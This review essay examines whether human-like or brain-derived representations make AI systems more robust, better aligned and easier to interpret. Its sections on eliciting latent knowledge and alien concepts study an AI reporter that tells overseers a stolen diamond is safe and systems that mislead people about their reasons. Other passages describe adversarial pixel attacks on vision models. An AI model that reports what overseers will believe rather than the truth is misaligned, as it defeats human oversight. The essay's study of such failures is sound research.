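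The experiments with human data are more informative. The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, asking a police officer for directions or refusing to pay a taxi driver. They asked 200 people how similar the actions were. Another 200 people each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness, with 20 people per scale. The researchers also collected similarity ratings of the actions from 20 language models. These matched the human similarity ratings only modestly, with correlations from 0.063 to 0.396.

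Each agent used one model's table and learned one of the ten scales. It had 1,000 steps to learn about 25 of the actions. At each step it chose from ten of them and received the human rating of its choice, with a little random noise. The researchers then tested it on the other 25 actions without letting it learn any more. They repeated this 100 times for each model and correlated the results with how closely the model's table matched the human one:

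| Scale | Average rating earned on new actions | Number of bad choices while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.631 | 0.139 |
| Integrity | 0.610 | 0.218 |
| Loyalty | 0.598 | 0.095 |
| Social status | 0.550 | −0.188 |
| Compassion | 0.533 | 0.132 |
| Popularity | 0.453 | −0.204 |
| Honesty | 0.405 | −0.122 |
| Fairness | 0.353 | −0.180 |
| Enjoyability | 0.225 | −0.151 |
| Difficulty | −0.241 | −0.174 |

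For nine of the ten scales, agents with more human-like tables chose better among the new actions. Wynn and colleagues report no significant benefit for the tenth, difficulty. They suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual for a shared table to help. This fits the worry about the parcel, that a table of similarities helps only with the judgments that follow it.

The results for safety during learning are mixed. An action rated below 50 counted as a bad choice, so if more human-like tables help, the correlation in the last column should be negative. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion it was positive, so agents with more human-like tables made more bad choices. Wynn and colleagues found that these agents chose more actions rated just below 50 but far fewer with very low ratings, which is reassuring if the aim is to avoid serious harm.

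The correlations are also less certain than the reported p-values suggest. Most of the p-values are below 0.0001, even for correlations of about 0.13. With 20 models, p-values that low are possible only if the researchers counted repeated runs of the same model separately, and repeated runs don't add new tables. The models with more human-like tables may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

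In another experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by moving the models' tables gradually towards the human one and changing nothing else. The agents' performance improved for every model, which is better evidence that the table itself made the difference.

Wynn and colleagues also wanted to know whether a human table helps with any task at all, so they rewarded agents for the number of characters in an action's description. For comparison they made a table in which descriptions of similar length counted as similar. While the agents were learning, the length table did better at this task, with an average reward of 80 against 70 for the human table. When the reward was morality, the human table averaged 80 and the length table 44. On new actions, the human table led to about 18 immoral choices in 1,000 steps and the length table to 438. (The length table did slightly worse than the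 human one on new descriptions in its own task, and the researchers found that its results depended heavily on how they had split the actions.)

The control shows that the human table's advantage is specific to certain tasks. But text length is a weak baseline. A harder test would compare the human table with a sensible but not human-like one, such as a table that groups actions by their legal consequences.

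The human similarity ratings may also contain some of the moral information the system is meant to learn. Wynn and colleagues asked people how similar the actions were without saying in what respect, and many of the actions were plainly unfair or rude. Some people may have rated two actions as similar because both were wrong. The ratings would still be useful, since a system could collect the same judgments, but the advantage would then come partly from the moral information in them.

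These experiments all simplify learning in two ways. First, the agents' representations stayed fixed, whereas the CoinRun agent formed its own while it learned. Further training might change human-like representations that a system started with. Second, the reward came directly from the human ratings, so an agent could have learned reversed ratings just as easily.

In a test closer to current AI, nine chat models chose actions from text descriptions, with their earlier choices and rewards listed in the prompt. Models with more human-like similarity judgments earned slightly higher average rewards (a correlation of 0.1) and made slightly fewer immoral choices (−0.16). Most of the models averaged fewer than one immoral choice. Wynn and colleagues think this is because developers had already trained them extensively on human preferences. If so, the task left little room for more human-like representations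 to improve the results, and a harder one would be needed to show whether they help such models.

### Inferring a goal from what someone does

People don't always rate actions, so a system may have to infer what someone wants from what she does, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The standard method looks for the preferences that best explain a person's behaviour, assuming that she knows her situation and mostly chooses well. In the example from Rane and colleagues, that assumption fails because Alice doesn't know about the unlocked building.

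Suppose that an observer sees Alice go for coffee in three neighbourhoods, each with a bakery and a fast-food place. In the first, the bakery is on the street, and she goes there. In the other two it is behind an unlocked building, and she goes to the fast-food place. Assume that if she thinks she can reach both, she picks the one she prefers 90% of the time, and that if she thinks she can reach only one, she goes there. The probability of these three trips is then:

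| Alice prefers | Does she know about the unlocked buildings? | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| the bakery | yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| the bakery | no | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| fast food | yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| fast food | no | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The standard method assumes she knows about the buildings, so it uses only the first and third rows. If both preferences were equally likely beforehand, it gives a 90% chance that she prefers fast food (0.081 out of 0.09). An observer who considers all four rows, and thinks them equally likely beforehand, gets an 83% chance that she prefers the bakery (0.909 out of 1.09).

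Rane and colleagues simulated this situation in small grids with two goals and several blocks. Some blocks had notches that a walker could pass through, but one kind of walker treated every block as solid. When only one of three grids let such a walker reach its preferred goal without a notch, the standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference. A method that jointly inferred the walker's preference and its understanding of the notches inferred the preference correctly. The two methods did equally well when the walker understood notches.

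They also give an upper limit on how much a system can lose by ignoring the person's view of the situation. The limit is the largest possible reward, times the greatest mismatch between what an action does and what the person thinks it does, times γ/(1 − γ)². Here γ is the weight on a reward one step in the future compared with the same reward now. The last factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the limit rises quickly as long-term consequences matter more. The actual loss may be far smaller.

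To test whether people take each other's concepts into account, Rane and colleagues showed 100 participants replays of the same walks. The participants judged which goal each walker preferred and whether it realized it could use the notches. In three of the four scenarios, 98% or 99% inferred the preference correctly. In the other, where the walker wanted a goal that it mostly thought it couldn't reach, 70% did. Participants' answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and 0.757 with the standard method's, though each correlation rests on only four scenarios.

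The joint method succeeded partly because the researchers had told it which misunderstanding to look for. They acknowledge that someone might overlook any of countless features in a real situation, and that a simple model with the possibilities written in by hand would not be enough. Human-like representations could help with this. A system that divides a street into road, pavement and bike lane, as people do, would have a more useful list of what a pedestrian might miss than one that divides it into patches of colour.

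But the participants had human concepts and had been told in the instructions that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, and 30 of the 100 still got the hard case wrong.

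## Results of training models on human and brain data

Wynn and colleagues gave their agents ready-made tables of similarities, but most AI systems form their own representations as they learn, so a developer who wants human-like ones has to train for them. Researchers have tried this with brain recordings from mice, monkeys and people, and with people's judgments of which things are alike.

Mineault and colleagues follow DeepMind in dividing technical safety into robustness, specification and assurance. A robust system safely handles inputs its developers didn't expect. A well-specified one does what people mean, even when their instructions are ambiguous. Assurance is people's ability to check that a system works as intended. Mineault and colleagues list training on brain data as a possible way to improve robustness and specification. Most experiments so far have tested robustness in networks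 that recognize objects in pictures.

If a network improves after training on brain data, the brain data may not be the reason. Any extra training objective can act as a regularizer, a constraint that stops a network from fitting chance patterns in its training examples. For example, the penalty on large weights in ridge regression is a regularizer that contains no information about brains. To find out whether the brain data matter, researchers need a control network that receives the same extra training with the data scrambled, or replaced by random numbers or by data that are easier to collect.

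### Matching the visual cortex of monkeys

One of the clearest positive results comes from Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*. They implanted electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex of six macaques and recorded its responses to pictures. They then trained all of an object-recognition network to keep its accuracy while making one of its late layers more like the cortex of three of the monkeys. They measured likeness with centered kernel alignment, which compares two systems' tables of similarities between pictures and equals 1 when the tables have the same pattern. The other three monkeys were used to check that the network hadn't just learned the quirks of particular animals.

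Dapello and colleagues varied the training to produce many versions of the network, some closer to the held-out monkeys' brain activity than others. The closer versions matched people's behaviour on individual pictures more closely and resisted adversarial attacks better. The attack adjusted a picture's pixels in many small steps, each of which increased the network's error, while keeping the total change very small.

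The gains carried over to pictures with a different visual style, but not to kinds of object missing from the recordings. If the recordings covered cars but not bicycles, a driving system trained this way would become harder to fool only about cars. This is a serious limit because safety depends on how a system behaves in situations nobody prepared for.

The improvement didn't extend to other kinds of object. A general-purpose regularizer would probably have helped with those too, so the network may have learned something specific from the recordings. But the extra constraint applied only to pictures of the recorded kinds of object, so it might have had little effect on other pictures even if it hadn't come from the recordings.

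### Replacing the brain data with something else

The visual cortex processes an image in stages, from V1 through V4 to inferotemporal cortex. V1 responds to simple features such as edges and bars. Most early attempts to train networks on brain data used V1 (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026, *Monkey upload*). In one, researchers trained a network to classify small photographs, with a penalty that pushed an early layer's similarity table towards one from mouse V1. The resulting network was more robust to random noise and adversarial attacks.

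In *Pixel-based similarities as an alternative to neural data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2025) found that the similarities in the mouse data used for this penalty correlated with the similarity of the pictures' raw pixels. They computed a table of similarities from the pixels alone and used it in the penalty instead. Their networks also became more robust to a range of attacks in which the attacker sees a network's outputs but not its inner workings. The mouse data may still contain something useful that the pixels don't. But a network can evidently gain robustness from this kind of penalty without any neural recordings, so the gain with V1 data is weak evidence that brain-like representations in particular improve robustness.

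Federer and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2020 with V1 recordings from monkeys. Jain and colleagues report that the recordings made a network more accurate and less easily misled by wrong labels in its training set. Random numbers with similar statistics had the same effect, as did shuffled versions of the recordings. Jain and colleagues think this is because V1 responses change a great deal with slight changes in the picture, which makes them noisy enough for artificial noise to work as well.

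The researchers hoped that adding later stages of the visual system would help more. They trained a small network to sort photographs into 100 categories while three of its layers learned to match recordings from macaque V1, V4 and inferotemporal cortex. The recordings came from 166 neurons in V1, 88 sites in V4 and 168 sites in inferotemporal cortex. They then tested the network on photographs with 19 kinds of corruption that were not used in training, such as pixelation and heavy JPEG compression. They repeated each training run ten times from different random starting points.

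Training on all three stages with a matching method from earlier work did not significantly improve performance on any of the 19 corruptions. Training on inferotemporal cortex alone helped with two. The researchers then tried two other methods on all three stages. InfoNCE, which makes the network's response to a picture more like the brain's response to that picture than to other pictures, helped with two corruptions. VICReg, which pulls the two responses together while keeping the network's representations varied, helped with four.

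When Jain and colleagues randomized the brain data, InfoNCE did just as well, so its gains didn't depend on what the neurons had encoded. VICReg did slightly worse, so the brain data may have contributed something. Jain and colleagues interpret their results as support for using neural data, but that support is thin, because the best method reliably improved performance on only 4 of the 19 corruptions and kept most of its benefit on randomized data. The network was also weak by current standards, with about 45% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so stronger networks might respond differently.

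### Robustness without resemblance

Adversarial training is a standard way to make networks harder to fool. Developers generate adversarial pictures while the network learns and train it to label them correctly. This is slow and may fail against new kinds of attack, but it is a baseline for training on brain data.

*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) compares the robustness of artificial networks with that of neurons in macaque inferotemporal cortex. The researchers used slightly altered pictures as adversarial attacks on the neurons, and found that the units of adversarially trained networks were at least as hard to disturb. If so, a network that copied these neurons exactly might gain less robustness than researchers had hoped. The monkey as a whole could still be harder to fool than its individual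 neurons, because its decisions draw on many of them.

Adversarial training doesn't seem to work by making networks process images more like monkeys, either. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared networks with recordings from the V4 and inferotemporal cortex of two macaques viewing 3,200 pictures in eight categories. For each pair of categories, such as boats and planes, they found the weighted sum of a system's activity that best separates the two, which gives each picture a score for how strongly that activity favours one category over the other. They correlated two systems' scores over the same pictures, correcting for measurement noise.

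The two monkeys correlated at 0.57 with each other, while 43 standard networks correlated with the monkeys at 0.29 on average. Networks that were better at classifying photographs matched the monkeys less well (a correlation of −0.70). Adversarially trained networks closely resembled one another but matched the monkeys even less well than a representative set of standard networks. This is compatible with Dapello and colleagues' results, since training on brain recordings may make a network more robust even if some other ways of making it robust also make it less brain-like.

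Even among networks not trained to be brain-like, resemblance to the brain is only weakly linked to robustness. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested 118 vision models from the Brain-Score library against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The attacks were run at three strengths, changing each pixel by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 step on a scale of 255. The models' average neural score explained at most 13% of the differences in robustness. Their average behavioural score explained 7.1%, and only at the weakest strength. Scores on engineering tests, such as recognizing objects at low contrast, explained up to 27%.

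A few individual benchmarks, many of them concerning texture or shape, predicted robustness much better than the averages did. One measures how often a model goes by shape when a picture's shape and texture conflict, as in the cat with elephant skin. Copying a particular human habit, such as relying on shape, may therefore help robustness more than raising an overall score. But Hoak and colleagues only compared existing models, so a third factor could explain both the habit and the robustness.

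Hoak and colleagues also question earlier findings that networks with a fixed simulation of V1 as their first stage are more robust. Most attacks follow the gradient, which indicates how changing each pixel would affect the network's error. If a network's design hides its gradient, these attacks fail even if some pictures would fool it. Hoak and colleagues had to drop seven of these V1 networks because AutoAttack would not run on them. They suggest that earlier tests may have overestimated the networks' robustness, but they didn't establish how easy the networks are to fool.

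### Training on people's judgments of similarity

Human judgments can take the place of brain recordings. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Nature, 2025). People group things at several levels, so they see a poodle as similar to other dogs, less similar to cats and very different from hammers. The researchers found that vision models don't capture all these levels. They trained a teacher model to imitate people's similarity judgments, then used it to train existing vision models further. The retrained models matched people better on a range of similarity tests, including a new set of judgments covering several levels. They also did better on standard machine-learning tasks and on data unlike their training data.

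This is the most encouraging of the vision results, since the gains extended to many tasks. But learning from a teacher network can improve a model even if the teacher wasn't trained on human data. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) observed that networks trained by a teacher tended to be more human-like and to learn better from a few examples. To attribute a gain to the human judgments, researchers need to compare the models with others trained by the same teacher before it was trained on those judgments.

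### When middling resemblance is worst

Few-shot learning means learning a new category from a handful of examples. It matters for alignment because people can't demonstrate everything they want. Sucholutsky and Griffiths predict a U-shaped curve, in which a model's few-shot learning gets worse and then better as its resemblance to people increases.

Their argument treats teaching as communication over a noisy line. A teacher sees a new object and describes it to a student by answering questions of the form "Is it more like this or more like that?" Someone describing a wolf, for instance, might answer that it is more like a dog than a horse. The student fits each answer into its own sense of similarity. Let ε be the share of such questions on which the student's sense of similarity gives the opposite answer from the teacher's. Each answer then carries this much information, in bits:

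C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

The number of answers that the student needs grows in proportion to 1/C:

| Questions on which the two disagree (ε) | Information per answer (C) | Answers needed, compared with full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 times |
| 25% | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 times |
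| 100% | 1 | 1 |

If a model disagrees with its human teachers on 50% of answers, their answers are no more useful to it than coin tosses. At 90% disagreement, a model that has noticed the pattern can reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time. Both very human-like models and very unhuman ones should therefore learn quickly from people.

To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They also tested how well the models recognized unusual pictures. The table shows the percentage of pictures that three groups of five models labelled correctly, with human-likeness measured by Pearson correlation:

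| Pictures | Most human-like | Closest to average | Least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs that fool most networks | 59.93 | 10.26 | 30.89 |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.57 | 39.16 | 51.33 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.06 | 26.90 | 38.11 |

The most human-like models did best on these pictures and those of average human-likeness did worst, and the same was true for learning new categories from a single example. The relation looks much weaker across all 491 models. After controlling for accuracy on ordinary photographs, the correlation between performance on these pictures and squared distance from average human-likeness was between 0.15 and 0.24, which explains at most 6% of the differences between models. For learning from a single example, squared distance explained about 20% of the differences when the new categories were similar to the pictures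 used to measure human-likeness, less for pictures of clothing, and less still for handwritten digits.

The data fit the theory less well than the matching shape suggests. In the theory, the worst student disagrees with the teacher on exactly half of the questions, as a student with an unrelated sense of similarity would. A student that disagrees more often has a sense of similarity closer to the reverse of the human one, and it learns faster only by reversing the answers. In the experiment, the middle group was the models whose agreement with people was nearest the average, which need not be near 50%. The least human-like models included the BEiT family, whose members all matched people poorly but learned well from a few examples. These models may have useful representations that differ from ours, in which case they would not need to reverse any answers.

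Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that close resemblance to human representations may be enough for these benefits but isn't necessary, and that developers who can't achieve it may do better to avoid resemblance altogether. Avoiding resemblance is risky advice on this evidence, because the researchers trained none of the models to be more human-like. Many of the models also belong to the same families, so they aren't independent cases. A developer who made one model slightly more human-like might not get the result expected from the curve.

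### Brain-tuned speech models

Training on brain data has improved what speech models represent. Oota and colleagues had found that these models match the brain's language regions mostly through low-level features of sound. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) trained three families of speech models further on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. The models then predicted new recordings from those regions better and relied less on low-level features to do so. They also did better on a range of other tasks, and their representations reflected meaning more strongly. An assistant that understands a request better can carry it out more accurately, but the experiment didn't test whether brain-tuned models were more inclined to do what people want.

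### An attempt to improve moral judgment with brain scans

In the experiment that comes closest to alignment, a small team of AI safety researchers tried to improve the moral judgment of language models with fMRI data, and failed. They used ds000212, a public dataset that neuroscientists at MIT had collected more than a decade earlier. Participants in the scanner read short descriptions of moral, immoral and neutral acts, some intentional and others accidental, and rated how moral each act was on a scale from 1 to 4.

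The raw scans were too unwieldy to train on because each could contain more than 200,000 voxels, including parts of the eyes, nose and skull, and because people's heads differ in size. The team instead used a version in which another research group had reduced each scan to 1,024 values, one for each of a set of overlapping brain regions.

The researchers used BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, four language models that read a whole text at once and are better suited to classification than to writing. Each model summarizes a text as a list of numbers, from 768 for BERT-base to 1,536 for DeBERTa-v2-xlarge. The researchers added one output that predicted the 1,024 brain values from this list, and another that answered questions from ETHICS, a collection of moral problems. They used only its commonsense portion, which tests ordinary judgments about everyday conduct. They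 then compared models trained on both the scans and ETHICS with models trained on ETHICS alone.

Training on brain scans produced no consistent gain across about 450 runs. BERT-large improved by about 1% on the harder ETHICS questions and 2.5% on the ordinary ones, but both differences were within the range of error. The other models showed no reliable improvement. Model size mattered more. DeBERTa, the largest model, did best, scoring 92.3% on the ordinary questions and 78.8% on the harder ones.

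The team also varied which part of the scan they used. Participants read each description over many seconds while the scanner took a measurement every two seconds. The team tried the average over the whole description, the middle, a point near the end, and four points matching its four sentences. The point near the end gave the best accuracy for three of the four models, but there was still no overall gain.

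Training on the scans didn't make the models more brain-like, either. The researchers computed brain scores for regions associated with moral reasoning, language and thinking about other people's minds, with visual regions for comparison. The scores did not rise significantly, and in most cases they were as high or higher before the extra training.

The team wanted to know whether brain-like representations of moral situations improve moral judgment, but they never produced a model with such representations. The failure therefore counts against the first premise of the case, that researchers can make a model's representations brain-like, but leaves open whether such representations would help.

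The researchers called the attempt inconclusive. The result made the task seem harder to them, but they did not consider it strong evidence that brain data can't help with alignment. Mineault and colleagues attributed the failure to too little data. The scans may also contain little usable information about moral reasoning, because fMRI is an indirect measure. The original researchers suggested that training on selected brain regions might work better than training on all of them.

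Even a gain from training on the scans would have needed a comparison with training on the participants' own ratings of each act, which the dataset also contains and which are much cheaper to collect. The team said they wanted to show that scans add something beyond these ratings. They adapted their code to use the ratings but ran no experiments on whether the ratings help.

### Premotor cortex and a robot's actions

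The experiments from 2025 and 2026 described so far tested how well models recognize pictures or match human and monkey responses. None trained a system on human or brain data and then checked whether it pursued the intended goal in a new situation, the kind of check Langosco and colleagues made by moving the coin.

*Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (Jadhav, 2026) studies action rather than perception. Some robots learn partly from videos with no record of the robot's commands. Moto, an open-source system of this kind, compresses the change between two frames into eight codes from a vocabulary of 128. The robot's control program works with these codes, so it treats two movements with the same codes as the same action.

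The training only requires the codes to contain enough information to reconstruct the later frame, so it doesn't determine which movements should share a code. Jadhav trained the system twice from different random starting points and gave both versions the same 1,280 clips. Even after he matched the two vocabularies as well as possible, they agreed on only 4.1% of the codes, compared with 3.9% for a random pairing. Proponents expect representations from brains to help with this kind of ambiguity, which also arose in CoinRun, where the levels didn't determine the goal.

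Jadhav filled it with recordings from the ventral premotor cortex of a macaque, a region that encodes hand actions, made while the animal drew shapes. He added a second aim to the training, so that shapes that produced similar activity in the monkey's brain would get similar codes. He left out five kinds of stroke, a circle and an L in four orientations, and used them to test whether the vocabulary had acquired the brain's way of grouping strokes. He also trained vocabularies on other targets:

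| What the extra training aimed to match | Correlation with premotor cortex on the new strokes |
|---|---|
| Premotor cortex | 0.52 |
| Premotor cortex with the stroke labels shuffled | 0.41 |
| Random numbers with similar statistics | −0.03 |
| Descriptions of the shapes in words | −0.06 |
| The motion of the pen | −0.17 |
| Nothing (two runs) | 0.24 and 0.26 |

The brain data did better than every substitute, but the shuffled recordings came close. That control was flawed because the shuffling let in activity patterns from three to five of the left-out strokes in each recording session. With one training run per target and one monkey, Jadhav can't tell whether the 0.11 gap is real.

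A much simpler comparison weakens the result more. The pen's initial direction, without any training, matches the monkey's brain activity on the new strokes at 0.65. The recordings cover only the start of each stroke, so they may mostly reflect that direction. Jadhav accepts that his results show no structure beyond the pen's movement. A developer could have supplied the direction without brain recordings.

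The extra training also had drawbacks. The vocabulary trained on premotor cortex reconstructed frames with 1.76 times the error of the ordinary ones, and it used only 44 of its 128 codes on robot videos, while an ordinary one used 126. Jadhav has not yet shown how the extra training affects a robot's performance. In a test he has fixed in advance, robots with the new vocabulary will attempt 1,000 chains of five tasks and must clearly beat robots with either of the two ordinary vocabularies. He will credit the neural data only if they also beat robots whose vocabulary came from pen movements.

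He also cites work by Kapitonova and Ball, who matched a controller's internal states to activity in the motor cortex and improved a simulated arm's reaching. Like Jadhav's planned test, their test measures skill. A safety test would have to measure how the vocabulary affects what a robot avoids. For example, researchers could penalize the robot for knocking over a cup and then see whether it also stops pushing a plate off the table.

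## Are human-like representations easier to inspect?

Watching a robot to see whether it stops pushing plates off tables tests its behavior only in the situations someone thinks to set up. If people could read a system's internal states, they might discover that it had learned the wrong goal before it acted on that goal. Interpretability research tries to make this possible.

To read a network's internal state, a person has to match a pattern in its activations to a concept she understands, such as "the patient has not agreed". If the network groups situations as she does, such a pattern probably exists and she can look for it. Otherwise, there may be no pattern for her concept, and the patterns that do exist may mean nothing to her. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* compares this to a modern physicist trying to explain electronics to people in the year 500. It adds that a system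 with alien concepts could more easily mislead people about its reasons, because they would struggle to check its explanations.

### Finding a human concept in a model

Ontology identification is the problem of finding a human concept in a model's own description of the world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses the example of a program that should turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal seems precise because diamond consists of carbon atoms that each bond to four others, but the program may predict its camera's pictures very well using a description of the world in which nobody knows how to find a carbon atom.

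A model's representation of a concept can also change after someone has found it. Suppose programmers define diamond for a model whose basic objects are atoms, and the model then learns nuclear physics. It now represents matter as protons and neutrons, so the old definition matches nothing until someone redefines carbon as a nucleus with six protons. According to Arbital, this kind of problem is likely to arise long before a system discovers new physics, for example when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

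*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where this problem affects safety. An AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI takes a proposed sequence of actions. People approve the sequences whose predicted video looks good. In some of these, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. The predictor can only get the video right if its internal state somehow reflects the tampering, so people would like to use that state to find out whether the diamond is still there.

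Christiano and colleagues consider training a second part, the reporter, to answer such questions from the predictor's internal state. People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

- A direct translator finds the information about the diamond in the predictor's state and puts it in human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator checks which point holds the diamond.
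- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

When the thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator says the diamond is safe.

Human-like representations could help by making the direct translator simpler. One proposal is to penalize complex reporters, because a translator only has to look up a few concepts, while a human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues point out that this fails if the predictor's description of the world is so large, or so different from ours, that looking up concepts takes more complexity than simulating a human. Suppose a human simulator takes 1,000,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) and the reporter has to cover 100 concepts. If each concept takes 200 parameters to find, the translator needs 20,000 and the penalty favours it. If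 each concept is scattered across the predictor and takes 20,000 to find, the translator needs 2,000,000 and the penalty favours the simulator. A predictor that divided up the world as people do would be closer to the first case.

A shared concept of the diamond's location doesn't rule out the simulator, though, because "what people will believe" is a human concept too. In another of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a robber rigs the camera before it is certain that he will steal the diamond. At that point the predictor can already infer that viewers will think the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A reporter that gains from answering early could say "safe" based on what viewers will think.

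### The pointers problem

The vault example assumes that the human concept refers to something real. *The Pointers Problem*, an online essay, is about what it means for a concept in one mind to correspond to something in the world or in another system's model. This matters for alignment because people mostly value things they infer and can't directly observe.

In the essay's main example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. One world contains a genocide in a country that gets little attention. The pictures don't show it, so she ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. She ranks another world low because its pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI could wrongly conclude that she wants massacres kept out of the news. But she cares about the victims, so the AI needs to connect her concept of them to the part of its model that represents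 them, whether or not she will ever hear about them.

Some concepts seem easy to connect in this way. Trees form a pattern that would help any system make predictions, so an AI with a very different model of the world could still recognize what people mean by "tree". But someone may also care about the happiness of ghosts, which correspond to nothing in an accurate model. According to the essay, an AI that adopts a person's model of the world may predict badly, but if it doesn't adopt that model, its own may have no place for the things she values.

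Training an AI to represent the world exactly as people do would avoid the second difficulty but create the first. The AI could instead keep an accurate model of the world and a separate model of the person's concepts, as Rane and colleagues' system did when it kept the true map of the town while inferring what Alice believed. An inspector would then need to know which model she was reading.

### Unnamed concepts and ungraspable ones

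Some unfamiliar concepts merely lack a name. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses the pawn in chess as an example of a concept that nobody would think of without the game, and predicts that advanced systems will invent many such concepts for their own tasks. A system that runs a warehouse might group the pallets likely to block an aisle within the hour. People have no word for these pallets, but they could learn the concept from a short definition and check how the system uses it.

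Other concepts may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Christiano and colleagues are most worried about messy mismatches, in which people might not even recognize a system's categories as abstractions. They think language models may already do some of their thinking in ways that are "quite alien". Suppose a system for judging loan applications has an internal feature that depends on thousands of details, none of which matters much by itself. An inspector could see that the feature is active whenever the system refuses a loan and still have no idea what the feature represents.

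One way to tell the two problems apart is to explain a feature to people, let them practise, and ask them to predict how it responds to new cases. They should succeed with the pallets and fail with the loans, because a label solves only the first problem.

Training on human judgments can't directly teach people either concept, because they can't judge similarity by a concept they don't have. It could push the system to use human concepts instead, which might make it worse at its task. Any loss in performance probably depends on the subject. The essay on alien concepts argues that there may be no better way to recognize dogs than by the features people use, so even very advanced systems may keep everyday concepts like ours. According to the essay, theoretical concepts will probably diverge, because people's concepts in physics have changed far more since ancient Greece than their concept of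 a dog.

### What studies of readability show

Evidence on whether human-like models are easier to read is scarce. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) considers whether similarity to human perception correlates with how interpretable a vision model's features are. It reports no known earlier work on this link. If that is correct, nobody had by then made a model more human-like and measured whether people could read its features better. To measure interpretability, the study had people describe features in their own words, then used a program that compares text with pictures to score how well each description fit the pictures that activated the feature most. As with robustness, a correlation across existing models would not show that training a model to be more human-like makes it easier to read.

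*ExpertLens* (2025) addressed part of this question by examining "expert" neurons in language models, the neurons that best detect a given concept. It measured how similarly a model represents two concepts by their overlap, the number of expert neurons they share divided by the number that are expert for at least one of them. If "cat" has 100 expert neurons, "dog" has 80 and they share 60, the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. Across 1,000 pairs of concepts, overlap closely tracked people's similarity ratings, and did so better than word embeddings, the lists of numbers that researchers had usually compared with human judgments.

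This result shows that human-like similarity can appear in small, identifiable parts of a network as well as in a whole layer. But the researchers started with human concepts and looked for neurons that detect them. That method can't find concepts that people lack, and it doesn't compare how easily people can interpret different models.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) tested readability more directly. It introduced automatic measures of, for example, how clearly the pictures that activate a model component share a theme, and whether the component responds to several unrelated things. In user studies, these measures correlated with people's judgments at above 0.74. Readability varied a great deal between common models and improved overall with a sparsity penalty, which encourages a network to use few components at a time. Developers can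 therefore make a model more readable without data on how people group things, so training for human-likeness would have to improve readability more than such methods do to be worth using for this purpose.

### Why a matching table can hide unreadable units

A network can match people's similarity judgments perfectly and still have units that make no sense individually. Suppose that one network has a unit for "animal" and a unit for "large", and that another network contains the same information rotated by 45 degrees:

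| Item | Animal unit | Large unit | Rotated unit A | Rotated unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Elephant | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Lorry | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Spoon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance between any two items is the same in both networks, so both match people equally well. For example, the mouse is 1 from the elephant and 1.41 from the lorry in each. But unit A responds equally to a mouse and a lorry, so a person who studied it alone would struggle to say what it detects.

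The information is still there, because subtracting unit B from unit A and dividing by 1.41 gives 1 for the two animals and 0 for the other items. A person can recover "animal" by combining units, but she has to know which combination to use, which is the ontology identification problem again. A real layer has thousands of units, so she can't try every combination.

Some theoretical work gives more weight to overall similarity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that the similarity of two networks' representations limits how far explanations of their inner workings can differ. Similarity here means that a linear map can turn each network's representation into the other's with little error, so the two networks in the table would count as the same. If the result also held for brains, a model similar enough to a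 human brain would have to work in a similar way. But a brain score usually tests only how well the model predicts the brain, so a high-scoring model may still contain a great deal that the brain doesn't.

### Readable concepts without brain data

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models develop a readable set of internal concepts without any training on brain data. They studied several Claude models with a new tool called the Jacobian lens.

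The lens estimates which words an internal state inclines the model to say, now or later. For a given layer, the researchers measured how small changes in the state h affect the model's final layer, and averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, J. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one text. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens then computes

word scores = W × J × h

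where W is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final state into a score for each word or word fragment. The highest scores give an inspector a short list of words.

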